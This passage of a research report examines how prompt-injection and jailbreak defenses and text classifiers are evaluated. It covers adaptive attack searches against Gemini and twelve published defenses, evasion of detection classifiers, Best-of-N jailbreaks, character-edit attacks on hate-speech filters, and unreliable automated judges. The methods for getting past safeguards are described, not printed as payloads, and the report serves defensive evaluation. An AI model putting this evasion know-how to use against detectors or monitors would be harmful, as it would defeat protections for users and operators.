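| Beam Search (adds strings of random text) | 98.6% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the attacker's single best message worked. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its message for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that without these further tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The choice of program mattered as much as the fresh search, because a tester using only Beam Search would have reported that the training solved the problem.

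For email, which was part of the training, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 percent. So the training helped, and it helped more with the kind of task it included. These tests covered the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than non-adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, using adaptive and non-adaptive versions of each of the three programs. The non-adaptive version did better in eight of the 24 combinations. They suggest that some defenses make the feedback guiding the adaptive search erratic, so the search misses messages that would work. Non-adaptive attacks are developed on the undefended model and don't depend on that feedback. A tester should run both versions and use the higher success rate.

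A strong attack can also provide evidence that a defense works. When Shi and colleagues added a written warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions, telling it not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell to 6.2 percent, even though the attack was aimed at the warning. They suspect the warning suits their fairly simple test and might do worse in a more complicated one.

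### Twelve defenses retested

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 published defenses for chatbots and AI assistants, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with a modest budget.

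For each defense, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work. One method used a language model to propose attacks and a program to keep and vary the most promising ones. Another trained the attacking model on its successes, and a third used the target model's internals. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. All of these methods repeatedly propose attacks, observe how the defended system responds, and use the response to choose the next attacks.

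| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Detection classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
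| Hidden checks | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

The gaps are very large. On a standard set of fixed attacks, the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1 percent, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 percent. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it wasn't just exploiting flaws in the automatic scoring. They caution against using the numbers to rank the defenses, since the tests differed between defenses.

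The detection classifiers are the most relevant to this report because they are text classifiers in the strict sense. They label a text as safe or unsafe before the assistant acts on it. Three of the four are BERT-based models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The attacker received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every try. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the detector and made the assistant do what the attacker wanted, so the rates reflect the assistant's behavior as well as the detector's errors.

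PIGuard did noticeably better than the rest, but attacks still succeeded against it 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful messages didn't look harmful when read on their own. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many more harmless texts, and these detectors already had more false positives than the other defenses.

Even these rates are lower bounds. The automated search and the human competitors both attempted a selection of scenarios, and the search succeeded on 69 percent of them while the humans succeeded on all of them. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because a scenario counted as a success for them if any one of them solved it, but it shows that the search missed attacks that people could find. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defense spend time trying to break it by hand, since they are well placed to know where it is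 weak.

### One defense at three levels of attack

Tests of DataFilter show how the verdict on a defense changes as the attack gets stronger. DataFilter is a language model that deletes any injected instructions from incoming text before the text reaches the assistant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested it in three ways on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks.

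Wang and colleagues first tested DataFilter against four preset attacks. The most effective succeeded 42.5 percent of the time with no defense, and none succeeded more than 1.2 percent of the time with DataFilter. They then wrote their own attacks, which included text addressed to the filter and meant to stop it from deleting anything. Those succeeded 15.7 percent of the time with no defense and never with DataFilter. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that the defense had passed an adaptive test.

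The third test used the automated search from the 12-defense study. The search succeeded every time with no defense, 83 percent of the time with DataFilter, and 94 percent of the time with the detector PromptGuard. DataFilter was the best of the five defenses in this test, but it lowered the success rate by only 17 percentage points, whereas earlier it had given almost complete protection.

The second test was adaptive in the usual sense, because the people who wrote the attacks had built the defense and knew exactly how it worked. But they wrote a fixed set of messages and didn't revise them based on the filter's responses. Knowing how the defense worked was not enough to expose the weakness without a search. Wang and colleagues list the third test's result among DataFilter's limitations, although their abstract mentions only the near-zero rates.

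### Do such attackers exist?

These tests arguably give the attacker more help than a real one would have. The search that broke DataFilter assumes knowledge of the system and its defenses, and Wang and colleagues describe it as "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario". A stranger who emails a company doesn't normally see its detector's confidence score, and may never learn whether the message got through.

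Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle security engineers have followed since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. A defense that depends on secrecy can fail completely once the secret is out. Little about DataFilter is secret, because Wang and colleagues have released the model publicly. An attacker can practice on a private copy, with as many queries as their own computers allow, and the operator will see nothing until the attacker sends the finished message.

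Knowing how the defense worked helped attacks on MELON, one of the 12 defenses, but most succeeded without that knowledge. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different, hidden task, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions in both runs. A search given no information about this method succeeded 76 percent of the time, and full knowledge of it raised the rate to 95 percent. The human competitors also found successful attacks in every case tested, with only limited information and feedback.

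Not every attacker will succeed nine times out of ten. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether they could break each defense, and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. An operator who mostly faces copied messages can expect results closer to the preset rates. Those rates are no use for planning against a strongly motivated attacker, who may cause most of the harm. It makes sense to report both rates and say which attacker each one describes.

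### Thousands of copies of one attack

Using many attacks does little to show that a test is strong if most of them are versions of the same trick, though developers sometimes cite the number when others doubt their tests.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are rewordings of a single trick and the other 100 are spread over nine different ones. A defense that blocks only the common trick would have an attack success rate of 10 percent. But it would fail against nine of the ten tricks, so an attacker who tried a few of them would get through almost immediately.

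*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that this happens in practice. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

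The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The highest success rate of any of the three attacks was 47.5 percent against this copy and 27.5 percent against the other. With only 40 test tasks, those rates represent 19 and 11 successes. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, which just includes zero. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

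The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare only wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool had satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Using the same tricks in training and testing causes another problem. Wang and colleagues trained DataFilter partly on messages that tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, and tested it on differently worded messages of the same type. That shows whether the filter can handle new wording, but not how it would do against a new kind of attack, although their test set also included some other types.

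A better method is to sort the attacks by technique, keep some techniques out of the training set, and report the success rate for each technique along with the number of techniques covered. PIPETTE, a system described in Zorz's report, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding techniques it hasn't used before. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time, on average, against models trained this way. Attackers who could revise their messages over about 250 tries broke up to 10 percent of the 40 test tasks. Because there were so few tasks, the Wilson interval for that figure is wide, from about 4 to 23 percent, and attackers with more tries might have broken more.

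## Checking that the counted successes are real

A stronger attack raises the measured success rate, but some of the extra successes may be false. Attack programs count every change in the classifier's label, even when the edits also changed the correct label.

TextFooler, for instance, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a positive film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, but a person might also have read the new version as negative. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, where they checked how often attack programs break the rules they are supposed to follow.

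### Rules for an acceptable edit

Morris and colleagues divide these rules into four kinds and illustrate them with edits to the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Rule | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still says the same thing | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "conpp$haaare", "5umm3r's" |
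| Non-suspicion | A reader wouldn't suspect tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap words for synonyms. Readers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker also found more errors after the attack than before it in 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's.

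A stricter version of TextFooler kept the same search but required much closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and it rejected any edit that the grammar checker flagged. The average ratings rose to about 4. On three review datasets, the success rate against BERT fell from 85–93 percent to 5–14 percent. Most of the fall came from requiring closer synonyms. On the Yelp reviews, dropping that requirement raised the rate from 5.3 to 74.6 percent, while dropping the grammar check raised it only to 5.8 percent.

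Loose limits had also distorted an earlier comparison. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, with 95 percent against TextFooler's 91.1 percent under the loose limits and 12 percent against 10.6 percent under the strict ones. However, GeneticAttack used more than 40 times as many queries as TextFooler.

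The strict limits reject edits that change a review's correct label, but they also reject edits that blur the meaning of a bad review or spoil its grammar and still leave it a bad review. The rejections therefore don't show that most of TextFooler's original successes were false. To separate the two kinds of edit, a tester has to ask people what label the altered text deserves.

### Asking readers for the label

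In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues checked edits made by people as well as by programs. They asked 43 online workers to fool a film-review classifier by replacing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change. Four attack programs edited the same 170 reviews. Other people, usually three or four per text, then rated how positive or negative each edited review was.

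The last column below is the product of the first two, which gives the share of reviews where the classifier's label flipped but readers still gave the original label.

| Attacker | Label flipped | Flipped texts that kept their label | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| GeneticAttack (a faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
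| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The workers beat GeneticAttack and BAE on the raw rate but fell behind both after the check. With only 170 reviews, the gaps are too small to settle the order, and Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale. Still, the raw rate clearly overstated the workers' success, because they had often fooled the classifier by changing the review's opinion. Their real successes took far fewer queries than TextFooler's, though, averaging 10.9 compared with 515.

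People don't always agree with the official label, even when a text is unaltered. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people using a mix of altered and unaltered reviews. Participants gave the original label to 71.86 percent of the texts altered by nine attack programs and to 88.78 percent of the unaltered ones. So ordinary disagreement accounts for part of the 28 percent of altered texts that participants labeled differently.

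A rough correction is possible if readers misjudge altered texts as often as unaltered ones, which is 11.22 percent of the time. For a task with two labels:

**Share that kept their label = (71.86 − 11.22) / (88.78 − 11.22) = 78%**

By this estimate, the correct label had changed for 22 percent of the altered texts. The figure was 4 percent for TextFooler and 43 percent for BAE and CLARE, two programs that use a language model to suggest replacement words.

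BAE did much better with Mozes and colleagues' raters, probably in part because of text length. The texts in the survey had at most 50 words, while a longer review has other sentences that still show the writer's opinion. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per text.

In both studies, most of TextFooler's successes on reviews seem to be real errors by the classifier, even when the altered text reads badly. The rates of 5 to 14 percent under strict limits therefore greatly underestimate how often it can cause an error. However, both studies used English reviews, and swapping a word might change the correct label more often in a hate-speech or misinformation test, so a tester can't assume the 96 percent applies there.

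### What a real attacker has to preserve

Strict limits on grammar and closeness to the original text make sense for finding clean examples of a classifier's mistakes. But they can badly understate the danger from a spammer, who only needs the advertisement to get through and be readable.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

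| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with changes nobody can notice | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past security guards |
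| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers the payload | Spam |
| No limit | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match know that the picture has been cropped to avoid detection, and don't mind. A spammer has even more freedom, because the message doesn't have to resemble any original. The attack success rate doesn't reflect this freedom, because testers measure it on a fixed set of texts. If no edit gets a message past the classifier, a real spammer can throw it away and write a different advertisement.

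In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security tests of text classifiers should prioritize getting past the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries over making small changes and writing fluently. They also point out that most earlier studies tested attacks on tasks such as sorting reviews, where security hardly matters.

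ROCKET is a program designed to imitate real attackers, and it needs only the classifier's decisions. It puts spaces or stray characters inside words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds harmless words such as "peace peace peace" to an offensive sentence. On hate speech, it succeeded 72.4 percent of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 10.4 percent and 78.5 queries for TextFooler. On documents containing sensitive information, ROCKET succeeded 84.5 percent of the time and TextFooler 23.9 percent.

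Those programs differ in how they search as well as in their limits. DeepWordBug, the character-altering attack, gives a cleaner comparison because Chen and colleagues ran it on hate speech at two strengths. Raising the setting from 5 to 25 increased its success rate from 56.4 to 85.4 percent, with almost no change in the number of queries. Crude edits don't work on every task, though. On spam email, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1 percent of the time and TextFooler 0.2 percent.

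Appearance matters more when the attacker has to fool a person after getting past the filter. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, cite fake reviews and phishing emails as examples. They note that suspicion comes in degrees. A reader would probably take "gaced" for a typo, but a review that mentions "social textures and lifelike" looks much odder. They had people rate on a scale how suspicious texts seemed, then trained a program to predict the ratings. An attacker could use that program to choose less suspicious edits.

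Many of the edits that current attacks make would look odd to a reader. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey judged 60.3 percent of the attacked texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4 percent of the unaltered ones. But they had been told to expect computer-altered text, and someone skimming an inbox may be less alert.

The rules for counting a success must follow from the threat model. For hate speech, readers must still recognize the abuse. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) studies this case, using toxic messages with typography changed to evade automated moderation. For phishing, the email must still be able to deceive its recipient.

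### When a program judges success

Asking people about every altered text is slow and expensive, so testers often use a program as the judge. In a test of a text classifier, software can check whether the label flipped, so the judge only has to decide whether the original label still applies, as in Lan and colleagues' tests of Jev. In a test of a chatbot, the judge must read each reply and decide whether the attack worked at all.

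Two numbers describe how well a judge tells real successes from failed attacks. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Suppose the true attack success rate is a. The judge counts a share TPR of the real successes, which adds TPR × a to the measured rate. It also counts a share FPR of the failures, which make up 1 − a of the attacks. On average, then:

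**Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)**

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for tests with one try per text, assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every text. A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange it to estimate the true rate:

**a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

If 10,000 attacks have a true success rate of 1 percent, a judge with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 2 percent counts 90 of the 100 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The measured success rate is therefore 2.88 percent, and more than two-thirds of the 288 counted successes are false. Putting 2.88 percent into the second formula gives the true rate of 1 percent.

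The same judge's errors matter little when attack success rates are high. True rates of 66 and 33.7 percent would be measured as 60.1 and 31.7 percent, which is still close to a halving. But if a defense lowered the true rate from 2 to 1 percent, the measured rate would fall only from 3.8 to 2.9 percent. Even if the defense stopped every attack, the measured rate would be 2 percent.

The correction is least reliable when the rates are low. Suppose people check 500 failed attacks and find that the judge counted 10 of them as successes. The Wilson interval for the FPR runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent, so a measured rate of 2.9 percent could correspond to a true rate anywhere from zero to about 2 percent. When the judge has counted only a few hundred successes, it is better to have people check them all.

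#### Errors that differ between systems

A judge can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on the first system, and 90 and 30 percent on the second. The measured rate is higher on the second system because the judge is more likely to label an attack successful there, whether or not it was.

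In real tests, a judge can make more errors on one system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that their judges often mistook one safe behavior of the chatbot Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A defense can also change the judge's error rate if it changes how the system replies. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a chatbot to produce meaningless text when it meets unsafe content, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that this may make judging even less reliable. The tester therefore needs to measure the judge's errors for each attack, both with and without the defense.

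#### A ranking that reversed

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) shows how much checking the counted successes can matter when comparing attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of jailbreak against four chatbots, used an automatic judge to pick out the apparent successes, and then collected 6,642 human labels for those replies. They corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of the counted successes that people confirmed.

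In one comparison, the Best-of-N (BoN) attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. BoN randomly changes characters in a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study, until the judge counts a success. If a judge counts 2 percent of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 tries of an attack that never works will produce at least one false success 87 percent of the time.

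The correction isn't exact, because multiplying by precision removes the false successes but doesn't restore the real ones that the judge missed. In the example with 10,000 attacks, it would give 0.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. The people in the study labeled only replies that the first judge had counted as successes, so their labels can't show how many real successes it missed. The correction may also understate BoN's success rate when the judge has flagged several replies to the same request, since only one of them has to be real for the attack to succeed.

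Adding more judges does not reliably fix this. On some kinds of request, the four other judges in the study agreed almost unanimously but usually contradicted the human labels. Their average accuracy was close to chance, although they were judging replies that another judge had already accepted as successes, which probably made the task harder.

### Relabeling a sample

For a text classifier, the check can take fairly little work. In the first section's example, an attack fooled the retrained filter on 320 of 950 messages, or 33.7 percent.

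The tester first decides what the edits must preserve. For a spam filter, this might mean that a reader would still call the message spam and could follow the offer. The tester then draws 100 of the 320 successes at random and mixes them with 100 unaltered messages. Three people label each message without seeing the original or the filter's answer, and the majority label is used. They should see the whole message and answer a specific question. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

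Suppose the raters give the original label to 80 of the 100 altered messages and 95 of the 100 unaltered ones. Allowing for their 5 percent disagreement on unaltered messages, about (80 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 83 percent, of the successes are real. The corrected rate is 33.7 × 0.83, or about 28 percent. With only 100 altered messages, the corrected rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 31 percent, before counting other sources of sampling error.

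The tester should repeat this for the original filter. Attackers may need heavier edits to get past a defended filter, so a larger share of the successes against it could be false. Correcting only one of the two rates would make the comparison worse than correcting neither.

If an automatic judge decided which attacks succeeded, people also need to label a random sample of the attacks it counted as failures. Otherwise the tester can't estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real successes that it counted as successes.

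The corrected rate of 28 percent may still underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The program stopped searching for edits to a message as soon as one flipped the label. If that edit spoiled the message, a longer search might have found another that flipped the label without spoiling it. The tester can check this by setting the program to reject the kinds of edit that the raters found invalid and running the search again.

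A report should give both the raw success rate of 33.7 percent and the corrected rate of 28 percent, along with the number of messages relabeled and the question the raters answered. Readers can use the raw rate to compare the result with older studies that didn't make this check, but the corrected rate is the better starting point for estimating what an attacker would achieve.

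## A defense that halved the rate, read in full

The MIT defense in the first section's example cut the attack success rate from 66 to 33.7 percent, according to Chandler's news story for the university. Xu and colleagues published the research paper in *Expert Systems* in July 2025, but Xu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, had already proposed both the one-word attack and the retraining in February 2023. The rival attacks in the paper date from 2020 and 2021, so its results don't cover newer ones.

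### What one word can do

When Xu and colleagues ran the attack program CLARE against a film-review classifier, 66 percent of its successful attacks changed only one word. They then measured how often each word in the classifier's vocabulary could cause an error by itself.

A word's flip capability, written κ (kappa), is the share of correctly classified sentences that the word can flip. The test substitutes the word at each position in a sentence, one position at a time. If the classifier gets the sentence wrong for at least one position, the word can flip that sentence.

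**κ(word) = sentences the word can flip / sentences classified correctly**

A classifier's robustness to one-word changes, written ρ (rho), is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the word can't change the sentence's predicted label, whatever position it is put in.

**ρ = pairs with no flip / (sentences × words)**

Here is an invented example with four news articles and a vocabulary of four words:

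| | "Linux" | "online" | "garden" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business article | flips | flips | holds | holds |
| Sports article | flips | holds | holds | holds |
| Election article | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Earthquake article | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| **κ** | **50%** | **25%** | **0%** | **0%** |

Thirteen of the 16 pairs hold, so ρ is 81.25 percent. The average κ is 18.75 percent, and the two add up to 100. They always do, because averaging κ over the vocabulary gives the share of all pairs that flip, and ρ is the rest:

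**ρ = 1 − average κ**

Both measures count a flip even if the new sentence is nonsense or should get a different label, so they reflect the classifier's sensitivity more than its vulnerability to usable attacks.

Xu and colleagues calculated κ exactly for two BERT classifiers by trying every word in every position. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews. On news, 95 percent of words could each flip the label of at least 6.5 percent of the articles, and "Linux" could flip 49 percent. Changing one word of a sports report to "Linux" doesn't change its topic, so the classifier had evidently learned to give that word far too much weight. On film reviews, the most powerful words were mostly negatives such as "never", which can reverse the opinion a review expresses, so some of those flips are correct.

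The paper found that on film reviews, a word in the top tenth of 1 percent of the vocabulary, a group of about 30 words, can flip about half of the sentences. Chandler instead takes the figure to mean that these words could account for almost half of all the flips in some applications. But the average word can flip 16 percent of the sentences, so even if the top 30 words flipped every sentence, they would account for less than 1 percent of all flips. Blocking those 30 words would leave nearly all the weakness in place.

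For the rest of their measurements, Xu and colleagues used a faster search. It uses the model's internals to estimate which replacements will do the most damage, tests those first, and by default stops after 512 failures in a row. It misses some flips, so it slightly overestimates ρ. For BERT on film reviews, it gave 86.4 percent, compared with 83.8 percent from the exact calculation.

### An attack with 50 words

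SP-Attack, short for single-word perturbation attack, uses κ to choose its words.

1. Estimate κ for the whole vocabulary and keep the 50 highest-scoring words.
2. Put each of the 50 into every position of the target sentence. A news article of 43 words, the average in the test, gives 43 × 50 = 2,150 candidates.
3. Test candidates on the classifier, in random order, until 50 of them have flipped the label or none are left.
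4. Among those that worked, pick the one that scores best on fluency and closeness to the original.

The attack counts as a success only if a program that compares sentence meanings scores the edited sentence above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

With no defense, SP-Attack succeeded on 73 to 94 percent of sentences, depending on the classifier and the kind of text. In four of eight settings, it beat the best of three programs that can change several words. On film reviews, it averaged 470 queries per text, compared with 1,460 for CLARE.

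Preparing the word list takes many more queries, 12,242 for each sentence used in the estimate. If the estimate used 1,000 sentences, the number Xu and colleagues used to measure ρ on training data, the list would take about 12 million queries. An attacker would have to attack about 12,000 texts before the queries saved over CLARE made up for that, which might suit a bulk spammer but not someone with one message to send.

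Getting the list also requires access to the model's internals or an insider who leaks it, but an attacker can prepare a similar list without either. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, collected word swaps that had changed the label a classifier gave to film reviews. They ranked the swaps by factors including how often each had worked and how far it moved the classifier's score. Their attack tried the best swaps first, up to 30 per text. It succeeded 99.7 percent of the time against classifiers that sort positive text from negative, using about 27 queries on average.

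### Retraining on altered sentences

SP-Defense trains the finished classifier on another 20,000 batches of sentences, many with one word changed. Each altered sentence keeps its original label, so the classifier learns to give the same answer despite the change.

In half of each batch, the program uses the model's internals to estimate which single replacement would most reduce the correct label's score, and makes that change. For each sentence in the other half, it randomly chooses whether to leave the sentence alone, replace a random word with another random word, or insert a word that is much more common under a different label, such as a word typical of technology news in a sports article. The insertions cover words outside the classifier's vocabulary, which some attack programs use.

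As Xu and colleagues describe it, the program doesn't check either that an altered sentence fools the classifier or that it still deserves its label. It may therefore occasionally teach the classifier to ignore a "never" that should have changed the label. But skipping these checks makes the program fast. Retraining BERT on news took 1.4 hours, compared with 15 hours for A2T, an earlier method that retrains on the output of a full attack. The defense also doesn't slow the finished classifier.

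### Which two rates the announcement compares

Xu and colleagues tested BERT and distilBERT, a smaller and faster version of it, on four kinds of text. They attacked 1,000 test sentences in each setting. These are SP-Attack's success rates, in percent:

| Classifier and text | No defense | Random words | A2T | SP-Defense | Fall from no defense, in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
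| BERT, news topics | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 59% |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 31.7 | 34% |
| BERT, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 82.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 13.3 | 16% |
| BERT, hate speech | 92.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 64.4 | 27.7 | 30% |
| distilBERT, news topics | 89.9 | 69.5 | 64.8 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 52% |
| distilBERT, film reviews (MR) | 73.2 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 73.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
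| distilBERT, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 85.1 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 73.0 | 12.1 | 14% |
| distilBERT, hate speech | 94.2 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 68.4 | 25.8 | 27% |

Chandler's 33.7 percent is the result for BERT on news topics. The 66 percent must be the 66.2 in the same row, which comes from retraining the classifier on sentences with random words swapped in. That baseline is useful for judging the research idea because it shows how much of the gain comes from choosing the words carefully. But an operator with no defense should compare 33.7 with 82.7 percent, and one choosing between defenses should compare it with the 62.7 of A2T, the best of the alternatives.

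So the announcement understates the improvement over no defense in this setting, but this setting also has the largest improvement in the table. Compared with no defense, the rate fell by half or more in only two of the eight settings, both news topics, where hardly anyone gains from an error. On hate speech, where people have a reason to evade the classifier, attacks on BERT still succeeded 64.4 percent of the time. That rate counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't show a platform how much abuse would get past the classifier.

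Chandler mentions that the gain in other applications was as small as 2 percent, which the researchers still consider worthwhile. For distilBERT on film reviews there was no gain. The undefended rate in that row, 73.2 percent, is probably the odd number, since it is far below the other seven undefended rates. CLARE succeeded against the same classifier 89.8 percent of the time, so SP-Attack may have done badly there. If so, the defense may have helped more than the row suggests.

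The paper's appendix has better results than the announcement. With RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, SP-Defense cut the attack success rate from 78.7 to 14.9 percent on news, from 85.9 to 26.9 percent on film reviews and from 86.1 to 32.3 percent on hate speech. On film-review sentences, the rate rose from 68.1 to 70.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The benefit depends on both the model and the text, so an operator would have to test their own combination.

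#### Points and percent

The paper's abstract says that SP-Defense "decreases the attack success rate of SP-Attack by 30.4% and 21.2%" for BERT and distilBERT. These figures are in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of text. There are two ways to state a fall:

**Fall in points = rate before − rate after**

**Relative fall = (rate before − rate after) / rate before**

For BERT, the average attack success rate fell from 87.6 to 57.2 percent, a drop of 30.4 percentage points, or 35 percent in relative terms. For distilBERT, the relative drop was 25 percent. Chandler's "almost in half" is a relative drop, so it isn't directly comparable to the abstract's 30.4 percent, which is a drop in percentage points.

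The gap between the relative reduction and the drop in percentage points is modest here because the starting rates are so high, and it grows as the starting rate falls. A defense that cut the rate from 4 to 2 percent would also halve it, but the drop would be only 2 points. Giving the rates before and after the defense avoids confusing the two measures.

### Accuracy before and after an attack

The next table shows percentages for each classifier without a defense and then with SP-Defense. The after-attack accuracies are calculated using the identity in the first section.

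| Classifier and text | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 93.7 → 94.3 | 16.2 → 62.5 | 91.5 → 97.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 87.7 → 87.5 | 5.7 → 33.4 | 86.4 → 99.8 | 77.2 → 83.1 |
| BERT, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 80.6 → 79.3 | 14.4 → 24.7 | 74.7 → 90.0 | 76.6 → 80.5 |
| BERT, hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 7.5 → 33.4 | 72.6 → 96.6 | 71.4 → 92.5 |
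| distilBERT, news topics | 94.0 → 94.3 | 9.5 → 53.7 | 91.7 → 97.6 | 91.6 → 93.6 |
| distilBERT, film reviews (MR) | 85.9 → 85.1 | 23.0 → 22.6 | 85.6 → 99.8 | 72.7 → 79.6 |
| distilBERT, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 78.7 → 78.2 | 11.7 → 21.1 | 75.8 → 88.3 | 74.3 → 80.2 |
| distilBERT, hate speech | 93.3 → 92.0 | 5.4 → 29.1 | 73.8 → 96.9 | 72.9 → 91.6 |

Under this attack, BERT labels about 63 percent of news articles with the correct topic with the defense and 16 percent without it.

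The defense has little effect on clean accuracy, which rose slightly on news and never fell by more than 1.3 points. But a drop of 1.3 points matters more for a classifier that is already accurate. For distilBERT on hate speech, the share of unaltered posts it misclassified rose from 6.7 to 8 percent, about a fifth more errors. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the extra errors were harmless posts it flagged or hateful ones it missed.

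### How ρ can be 99.8 percent when most attacks work

With the defense, BERT's ρ on film reviews is 99.8 percent, but SP-Attack still succeeded 61.8 percent of the time.

Part of the explanation is that ρ counts pairs, while an attacker needs only one word that works. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the remaining 0.2 percent is an average of 60 flipping words for every sentence. (Xu and colleagues left out punctuation and word fragments when they measured ρ, which reduced the vocabulary to about 20,000 words and the average to 40.)

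A ρ of 99.8 percent is compatible with almost any attack success rate. If every sentence had 40 words in the vocabulary that flipped it, an attacker who tried every word would always succeed. If every word flipped the same one sentence in 500 and no word flipped the rest, the same attacker would succeed 0.2 percent of the time.

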